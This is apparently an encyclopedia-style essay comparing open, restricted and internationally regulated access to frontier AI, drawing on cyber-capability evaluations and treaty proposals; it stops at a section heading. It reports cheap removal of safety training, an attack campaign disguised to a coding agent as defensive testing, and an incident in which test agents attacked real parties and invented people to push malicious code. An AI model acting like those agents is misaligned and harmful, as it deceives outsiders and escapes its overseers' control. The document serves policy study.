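# Regulated access to advanced AI under multinational oversight, compared with unrestricted access and strict capability control

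## The question and the basic terms

Regulated access under multinational oversight is one of three broad policies for artificial intelligence (AI) systems powerful enough to do great good and great harm. Under unrestricted access, anyone may obtain and use such a system without approval. Under strict capability control, governments or developers limit what systems can do or block their development, so that little or no dangerous capability exists. Under regulated access, approved parties may use the system on stated conditions and can lose that permission. Oversight is multinational when a body answerable to several states has the power to set, check and enforce the conditions.

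Suppose a water utility operates in a country where no company builds frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Its pumps and valves run on small industrial computers, some with software that is years old, and it has few security staff. The utility would like to use a frontier model to find unknown flaws in its software, so that it can repair or shield its systems before somebody breaks in. An attacker could use the same model to find the same flaws.

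One such model is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash any machine running it just by connecting. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance. Anthropic also reported that more than 99 per cent of them were still unpatched. Until users have installed a patch, knowing about a flaw is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Anthropic gave the model to chosen partners instead of releasing it to the public.

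US officials warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that had been central to a series of attacks on American water systems (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). In some towns the attackers affected water pressure and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution, though disruption was otherwise limited. Attackers once had to obtain such a device or study its manuals before they could do much with it, but AI has cut the time and expertise this takes.

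AI models differ greatly in how much they can help an attacker. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported that the security company Frenos gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked for complete attack plans. Three of the ten succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while the strongest American model with downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2 per cent. Turning a plan into a working attack would take further work, but many of the operators who would have to defend against it are short of staff and money and cannot easily interrupt an essential service to test or upgrade it.

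### Capability and access

People usually debate whether such models should be "open" or "closed". Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that this treats two decisions as one. The first is what limit to set on any system's abilities. The second is who may use a given ability, and under what conditions.

They express the two decisions as two limits. Let *C* stand for a system's capability and *X* for the breadth of access to it, from 0 (nobody has access) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously). The first limit, the Capability Boundary, is *C* ≤ *C*max. Nobody should build or deploy a system above *C*max, whatever the access rules. The second, the Accessibility Boundary, is *X* ≤ *B*, where *B* is the widest permissible access for a system of that kind. *B* shrinks as the system becomes more capable, acts more independently or works in a field where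 mistakes do more harm. It grows with demonstrated safety, and it reaches zero at *C*max.

If capability runs from left to right and breadth of access from bottom to top, unrestricted access is a flat line along the top, because *X* stays at 1 however capable the system is. Strict capability control is a vertical line placed far enough to the left to exclude dangerous systems. It does not by itself determine who may use the systems that remain. Regulated access is a line that slopes downwards, because permission narrows as capability rises. Under unrestricted access, the utility and the attacker both have the flaw-finding model. Under strict capability control, neither has it, because nobody has built it or because the developer has kept the relevant skill out, for instance by filtering the training data. Under regulated access, the utility may use the model if it meets the conditions, and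 those conditions, if they work, exclude the attacker. Policies can also combine the limits. Toh and Jain, for example, place three tiers of access beneath a capability ceiling.

Neither axis shows who sets the limits. A developer can set them alone through services it runs itself, which is called structured access. A single government can set them through export control, a national law requiring a licence before listed technology goes to foreigners. A body of several states can also decide. The utility might face identical conditions in each case, but it would apply to a different party, which could also cut it off. The best-known international body with a comparable task is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects its use. Much of its inspection work serves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states gave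 up nuclear weapons and received a promise of peaceful nuclear technology.

Any rule that depends on capability needs a way to measure it. A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested several models on a simulated corporate network. Crossing the network involved 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reached step 17.

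The evaluators ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts, and they can hide a capability without removing it. The test therefore measured more of what the models could do than an ordinary customer would have had access to.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a cruder measure. Regulators like it because a developer can calculate it before training starts. European Union law, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The measure becomes less reliable over time, however, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the compute needed halves roughly every eight months.

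### The forms that access takes

Forms of access to an AI model differ mainly in who holds its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs, and the finished set contains everything the model has learned. Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks an access decision into three parts: which components of a model the developer shares, what kind of use it permits, and which groups receive that permission. The classification in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) ranges from fully closed models, which no outsider can use, to fully open models, whose weights, training data and code anyone may take and use without restriction.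 Four forms of access between these extremes matter most for the utility.

| Form of access | What the utility could do | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Ask questions and paste in code through the provider's own application | Logs, filters, limits on use, updates and the account itself |
| Programming interface (API) | Connect the model to its own software and scan its systems automatically | The same, although the provider sees the requests and may not see the software that sends them |
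| Permission to fine-tune | Train the model further, on data about its own equipment, through the provider's service | The same, with the added power to check the training data and withdraw the altered model |
| Possession of the weights | Run the model on its own machines, alter it, copy it and pass it on | No technical control over that copy; at most the terms of a licence |

The first three rows describe hosted access, meaning the model stays on its provider's computers, where the provider can log, limit and end its use. If someone used the utility's account to probe a neighbouring country's power grid, the provider could notice, investigate and close the account. It could also tighten the safeguards for every customer at once, or retire the model.

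Fine-tuning weakens this control but does not end it. Toh and Jain cite research in which a team used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove safety training from GPT-4, whose weights were never public. A provider can detect such an attempt and revoke the customer's access, but it can do neither once the weights are public. In 2023, another team undid the safety training of Meta's downloadable Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Developers have since adopted training methods meant to resist such tampering, but Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain how well these work against real attacks.

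Safeguards also weaken in the last row for a simpler reason. The only safeguard stored in the weights is the model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests. The filters that screen requests and answers, and the staff who watch for suspicious accounts, are part of the service around the model, so a downloaded copy comes without them.

The user gains the control that the provider loses. With hosted access, the utility has to send details of its network to a company abroad, and it can use the model only as long as that company and its government allow. If the utility runs the weights on its own machines, it keeps the data at home and nobody else can switch the model off, but it needs the hardware and the people to run it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. "Open source" normally also implies published training code and data and few limits on use.

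### Why nobody can recall copied weights

Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying one costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released as an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost all of them weights. At two bytes each, they take up less than six terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. Running a model that size takes far more equipment than storing it, but a copy can be stored indefinitely.

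A downloaded copy of an open-weight model also runs without any connection to the developer, so the developer cannot switch it off. Sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can remove one, and Bengio and colleagues regard this as a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers. Removal does little to stop a determined wrongdoer if somebody has already saved the files or posted them elsewhere. A provider of hosted access can correct a fault for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it.

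Users also fine-tune the copies, merge them with other models, compress them to run on cheaper machines, build them into software that acts on its own, and upload the results for others to alter again. Toh and Jain argue that evaluating the original model reveals little about these altered versions, because a model that passed can be turned into one that would have failed. Kembery and colleagues add that a bad decision to release a model in one country creates a risk everywhere, indefinitely. This hardly matters for a weak model, since the harm anyone could do with it is limited, but the developer of the flaw-finding model can move from hosted access to open weights at any time and can never reverse that move.

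Even with hosted access, thieves or insiders could take the model's weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers. A rival can also reproduce part of a hosted model's capability without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

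### Who makes frontier models

Very few organisations can make any of these decisions. The United States and China had 90 per cent of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI as of June 2025, and their companies have built virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. The United States alone hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The best-known American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the Chinese ones include Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Woodward and Rogoyski call the two countries producer states because they host frontier developers. They call all other countries, including the utility's, dependent states because they rely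 on those developers' models to varying degrees.

Cost explains much of this. Woodward and Rogoyski collect estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. On that trend, single runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 specialised chips, the normal size for frontier work in 2026, requires three to five billion dollars of capital and 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Skilled researchers are also scarce.

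The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. By 2026 a developer could spend less than ten million dollars to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train in 2023, so a determined dependent state can build something like last year's model. It can also run open-weight models on infrastructure it controls, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for government and critical systems. But it cannot realistically keep pace with the newest models, so it needs permission from abroad to use them. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

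Many governments are trying to reduce this dependence. CNAS (2026) counted 67 countries and the European Union backing "sovereign AI" projects by mid-2026, up from 16 governments in 2023. But more than three-fifths of the projects in its index have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. The American chip designer NVIDIA alone supplies processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

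## Unrestricted access

Under fully unrestricted access, a developer publishes a model's weights and anyone may download them without giving a name or a reason. A commercial service open to any paying customer can look similar, but the provider still hosts the model and can monitor its use. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a 2025 spying campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations, presenting the attacks to the model as defensive security tests. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign, which ran on its own service, although a few of the intrusions succeeded. If the group had used a downloaded model, no developer could have detected the campaign.

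Published weights often come with a licence. TechInformed reported, for example, that Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 under a custom licence. Such terms matter to a company that a court can reach but hardly at all to an anonymous attacker. Developers also withhold a good deal. Mozilla's survey *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

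### The case for openness

The first argument for unrestricted access is that if a few firms in two countries make all the frontier models and rent them out, those firms and their governments decide who benefits. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the specialised chips that AI needs. Most other countries cannot train a frontier model, but they can download one, choose a version small enough for ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. Mozilla points to uses that a large firm would have little commercial reason to support. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

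Unrestricted access spreads the use of AI much further than the ability to make it. Gomes accepts that running somebody else's model does not teach a country to train one. Chinese companies now lead in open weights, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future models, for instance if somebody used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. Later restrictions cannot take back models a country has already downloaded, but those copies lose value as newer models appear, so the country still depends on new releases that it does not control.

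Day-to-day independence is easier to secure. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, lists the benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Users of an open-weight model can adapt it to a particular task and build on a version that no provider can change or retire. The businesses that had built Anthropic's models into their work before the withdrawal of June 2026 had no such protection. Researchers can also study the model's internals, and some of the institute's own safety research requires the weights.

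When a model's training data stay secret, outsiders can examine what the model does but cannot check what it learned from, though customers of a hosted service can see even less. The largest open models need expensive hardware, which also limits their use, but they are often cheaper to use than closed ones, including for attackers. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' list prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made the least progress.

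#### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Supporters of open weights reply that they also help defenders. In July 2026, several OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards, in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, got into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the research organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

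How quickly security fixes reach users matters a great deal. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied fixes for Firefox that were already public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August, turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The defenders were exposed because the fixes took time to arrive. A better model for finding flaws would not have helped them, since they had already found and fixed these ones.

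It is less clear how much harm follows in practice. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if somebody had published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. Critical software flaws then came to light in a wave that some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" understated the expense and hard work ahead for the software industry. Lambert also noted that finding a flaw is one of several steps in an attack. To use the Firefox attack, for example, a criminal would still have to get victims to visit a prepared website.

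The October wave is evidence for both sides, since somebody can now repair each exposed flaw. But the benefit goes to organisations able to make those repairs. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on research about poorly funded organisations with old systems, which face better-equipped attackers and cannot make use of AI defences. Open weights remove the need for permission to use a model and lower its price, but they do not provide the staff to check its findings or the time to install repairs.

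#### Can anyone hold the line?

The remaining argument for openness is that restriction is futile once others publish equally capable models. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that in the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and the government had dismantled most of the controls by 2000. Gomes makes a similar argument about AI and adds that restriction without a supervised alternative pushes people to use AI where nobody can oversee it.

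Encryption is an imperfect parallel, because a few capable programmers could write it, whereas very few organisations can train a frontier model. But one publisher is enough to make a model widely available, and several companies now release open weights, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon. Governments have been reluctant to stop them. Toh and Jain recount that a 2024 American government report found the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act if capabilities grew. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

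The futility argument is strongest against restrictions by a single developer or government. It would be weaker against an agreement covering everyone able to publish such a model, if that were possible. The argument also assumes that the open model is equal to the closed one. If the best open model is some months behind the best closed one, restricting the closed one still delays the spread of its abilities by those months.

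### The case against

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor, correct or withdraw the model. UK AISI concludes that this creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse if the model has dangerous abilities.

Under unrestricted access, people can run altered copies of a model that nobody was required to test. Toh and Jain argue that the gap between the models evaluators tested and the ones people use widens with each generation of copies. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, with users increasingly adding altered versions of existing ones. A test of the original model therefore gives a lower limit on dangerous capability, because users can add tools and training, and an upper limit on the strength of safeguards, because users can remove them.

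Studies from 2023 and 2024, which used now-outdated models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, put the computing cost of removing a model's safeguards at between less than a dollar and a few hundred dollars. According to Gomes, UK AISI found in 2025 that removing them could still take only minutes. Gomes uses these results to argue against restriction, because one of the cheapest attacks worked on a closed model through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, so withholding the weights does not remove the weakness. This is a fair criticism of careless hosted services, though their providers can at least close an attacker's account.

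By 2026, open-weight models often had minimal safeguards for an attacker to remove. UK AISI reported in July that safeguards had barely impeded its tests of recent open-weight models.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

On 23 July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the fullest public comparison of an open-weight model with closed ones on hacking. Moonshot had introduced the model a week earlier and planned to release its weights within days. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests.

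ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The evaluators gave each model these flaws to turn into working attacks. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The other test was the 32-step simulated corporate network already described, which has about twenty machines. Each model started with a foothold inside the network and could process up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

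| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs through the network | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the two best |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the closed models' average score on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 of the network, well behind Kimi K3. From the one complete run, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

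The closed models were scored without the system-level safeguards that ordinary customers face, and Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal choosing between a downloaded Kimi K3 and an ordinary account with an American provider, the closed models' practical advantage was therefore smaller than the scores suggest, and Kimi K3, though weaker, may have been more useful for some tasks.

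The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is also uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot AI hosted the model limited which tests the evaluators could run, while the estimates for other models draw on more tasks of more kinds. Forty-one flaws in one browser component are weak evidence of how well the model could attack other systems, such as the controllers in a waterworks. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberate path to the goal. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, points in the same general direction. Irregular found the model substantially more reliable over long attacks than the open-weight models it had tested before, although in some runs the model did promising research on flaws without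 turning it into a confirmed break-in.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, Moonshot AI tried to improve the model without making it more useful to attackers. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training so that the release would not push the limits of what freely available models could do.

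The cuts had a modest effect. On Moonshot AI's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks. A version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent, and the released version solved 81 per cent. Further training had added 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed fewer than ten. Much of the skill probably comes with general programming ability, and on one programming test Kimi K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By Moonshot AI's count, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 per cent on the hacking test, so an attacker who found the new Kimi too limited could download that instead.

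UK AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which had represented the frontier of closed models in June, and that no open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest network. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) adds that the evaluators again disabled the closed model's safeguards and ran Kimi as Moonshot AI served it. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and a successful run cost about $42.

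### How far open models lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the general gap between open-weight and closed models in days, counting from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a common index to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the day of its release. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, 29 days later, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

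These figures are at the short end of the estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months for the best open models since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Raschka also points out that laboratories may reach a given score with private models before they release anything, which would put open models further behind the best existing systems than behind the best ones on sale.

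Open-weight models appear to lag further behind closed models in hacking than in general ability. UK AISI estimated the hacking lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and said in December that it had stayed about the same. Barry reached a similar figure for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights appeared about two months after a closed model of equal general ability, but about five months after one of equal skill in UK AISI's attack tests. Moonshot AI's cuts may account for part of this difference.

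Danger can grow even if the lag between open and closed models stays constant, because open models keep acquiring abilities that only closed models had a few months earlier. UK AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If every developer published the weights of its best model as soon as it was ready, defenders would lose this time.

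### What the utility and the attacker get

Under unrestricted access, the water utility can download a strong model and search its own software for flaws without anyone's permission. Running a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro requires expensive machines. The utility could instead use a smaller, weaker model, or rent the larger one from a hosting company that it would have to trust with its data. Its few security staff must still sort real flaws from false alarms and arrange repairs to equipment that has to keep running.

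Attackers get the same model as other users on the same day, and there is no account to close or usage log for investigators to read. One criminal group can also benefit from another's discovery by copying its altered version of the model.

The utility has some advantages over attackers because it knows its own systems, can start searching for flaws before anyone has broken in, and can defeat many attackers with a single repair. With enough staff and a quick way to install repairs, it could fix flaws before attackers exploit them. But if it has to wait months to take a pump out of service, an attacker with the same model has those months to find the same flaw.

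## Strict capability control

Under strict capability control, no one would have access to the flaw-finding model, so the water utility would avoid this race. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) used "capability control" for methods that limit what a very capable system can do, as opposed to methods that shape its goals.

The narrowest form of capability control removes one dangerous skill and leaves the rest of the model alone. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model kept most of its hacking skill. It may be easier in biology. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, though it might not survive fine-tuning.

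A general cap limits every developer's overall capability or, more often, training compute. It also covers dangers nobody has thought of, whereas removing a specific skill helps only against known ones. Some proposals would let a single institution exceed the cap on everyone's behalf.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed of these proposals is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt progress towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until researchers know how to build such systems safely, potentially for decades. If only the United States halted, a Chinese company might catch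 up in six months, so the treaty is meant to cover every country.

The proposal bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute in advance, use only approved training methods, and get written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10²² operations need no permission. Further training of an existing model may not exceed 10²³ operations. A technical body can make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ operations, for activities it considers safe, such as medical systems or self-driving cars.

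This ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, so the agreement would hold capability near its existing level rather than reduce it.

A cap on compute alone would not work for long, because training methods keep improving. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train at the start would take only 10²² a little more than four years later, and training runs of that size need no approval. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training of general-purpose models and into better AI chips. Governments would track the people able to do such work, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Research on particular applications would stay legal.

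States would also have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip at the time, in declared facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, and call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or attack the facilities of any state, member or not, if there was credible evidence that the state was trying to build superintelligence. A state could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment and would remain open to attack.

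The draft's most important gap is that inspecting a suspected site requires the council's consensus, so either producer state could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises protection and asylum. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign such an agreement and outline steps towards it, beginning with voluntary disclosures.

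### A single authorised builder

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a worldwide ban on training AI models above a computing threshold, with the consortium as the only exception. It suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ operations. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for systems that outperform people at most valuable work. Member states would make cloud companies block larger training runs and would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that stayed outside the consortium or broke its rules. National law would require audits and reporting above a lower threshold.

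Unlike the draft agreement, this plan lets advanced AI development continue. The consortium would start with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for designs whose limits it could prove. It would move to more capable models only after showing that the current ones were safe. Its first products would be specialised scientific tools for fields such as medicine, and all members would share the benefits. Staff would work in a guarded facility cut off from the internet, sign secrecy agreements and undergo regular background checks.

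Hausenloy and colleagues point out several weaknesses in their own proposal. One closed institution may make slower progress on safety than many independent groups would. Recruiting from every member state conflicts with keeping secrets. If a technique that lets a small, well-understood model do more leaked, it could make the largest models more powerful too. They leave open whether states would agree to the proposal.

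### A pause that depends on audits

After reviewing these and other plans, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which models above a compute threshold would face scrutiny instead of a ban. A network of government AI safety institutes, including UK AISI, would set and revise the threshold. The institutes or other public bodies would examine each model above it at intervals during development, with access to the model's internals. They could also require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a stated level. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military projects, and it makes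 no exception for an international laboratory.

The treaty is a borderline case of capability control because a developer that keeps passing its audits can keep building more capable systems, with no fixed limit. It works more like a licence, as regulated access does, but its conditions apply to building the system rather than using it.

The treaty's strictness would depend on who bears the burden of proof. Under one provision, the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the pause follows only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, so it is unclear whether training could continue after an inconclusive audit.

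### Dangers that come from the system itself

The main argument for all these proposals is that access rules govern only users, so even a perfect choice of users does not prevent a system from doing damage that no user wanted. Supporters also argue that nobody can yet guarantee that a very capable system will behave as intended, and that the possible damage grows with capability, so it is safer not to build beyond some level.

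A test in July 2026 gives this argument some support. UK AISI set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which the AI agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

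The user in this case was a government safety institute that had not asked the agents to deceive anyone, so stricter vetting of users would not have changed the outcome.

The test is weaker evidence that conditions of access cannot deal with the problem. The institute had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left the internet connection open. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs an error in the instructions made the exercise seem unsolvable within its limits. The institute's remedies are tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. A regulator could impose both on any approved user as conditions of access, but they would have to work better than the monitoring did in July, when the unsanctioned activity began on the 25th and the alarm came on the 28th. UK AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance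 stopped the attempts from succeeding.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examined whether the model might have taken the scenario for fiction. When the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

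Whether bad behaviour increases with capability is less clear. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so the improvement may not carry over to real use. Anthropic assessed cybersecurity incidents involving its own models and found that Mythos 5 stood out for biased reasoning and for recklessness or probing boundaries. It also found that biased reasoning had declined across its released models over time. This suggests that training affects how often a model misbehaves and capability affects how much damage it can do, so a capability ceiling limits only the damage. But Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning, which makes it hard for any developer to promise that its next model will be better.

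None of these agents came close to threatening humanity. Scher and colleagues base their case for that danger on reasoning about future systems and on expert opinion. They argue that a model's behaviour emerges from training, so nobody can reliably identify its goals or give it new ones. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These beliefs about systems that nobody has built are a reason for caution, but they cannot establish how much caution is justified given its drawbacks.

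The case for acting before training holds without such forecasts, even for someone who worries only about human attackers. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train a better one. If someone steals or publishes the weights, governments may be unable to recall it.

### Forgone benefits and concentrated power

A halt would also prevent much good. Scher and colleagues concede this but argue that people could keep using existing models while specialised systems continued to improve. That would avoid only part of the loss. For example, an exemption for specialised systems would probably not have allowed Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that can find software flaws.

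Whether a halt is worth the lost benefits depends on how long it lasts and how far it reduces the chance of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want room for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. Someone may accept decades without better AI for medicine if they put the risk at 10 per cent and expect a halt to remove most of it, but not if they put the risk at one in ten thousand or expect a secret project to break the halt.

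If the exempt consortium worked as planned, whoever controlled it would control the world's only advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues propose open membership and shared benefits to address this, but they would limit participation in the most advanced research and do not say how members would vote.

The draft agreement's ceiling applies to everyone, but the United States and China would hold most of the power over it. Their inspectors would approve other countries' larger training runs. The council would start with only these two members, though it could admit others, and it could amend the agreement without a vote of the other parties. The council would also have to approve every sale of chipmaking equipment, so a state that already depends on others could have that dependence written into the treaty.

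Scher and colleagues argue that having no agreement would be worse, because a private company would probably build the first superintelligence and between one and ten people might control it. This comparison is persuasive only if someone could build such a system fairly soon. Otherwise, the agreement would concentrate power to prevent something that was not imminent.

### Measuring the ceiling

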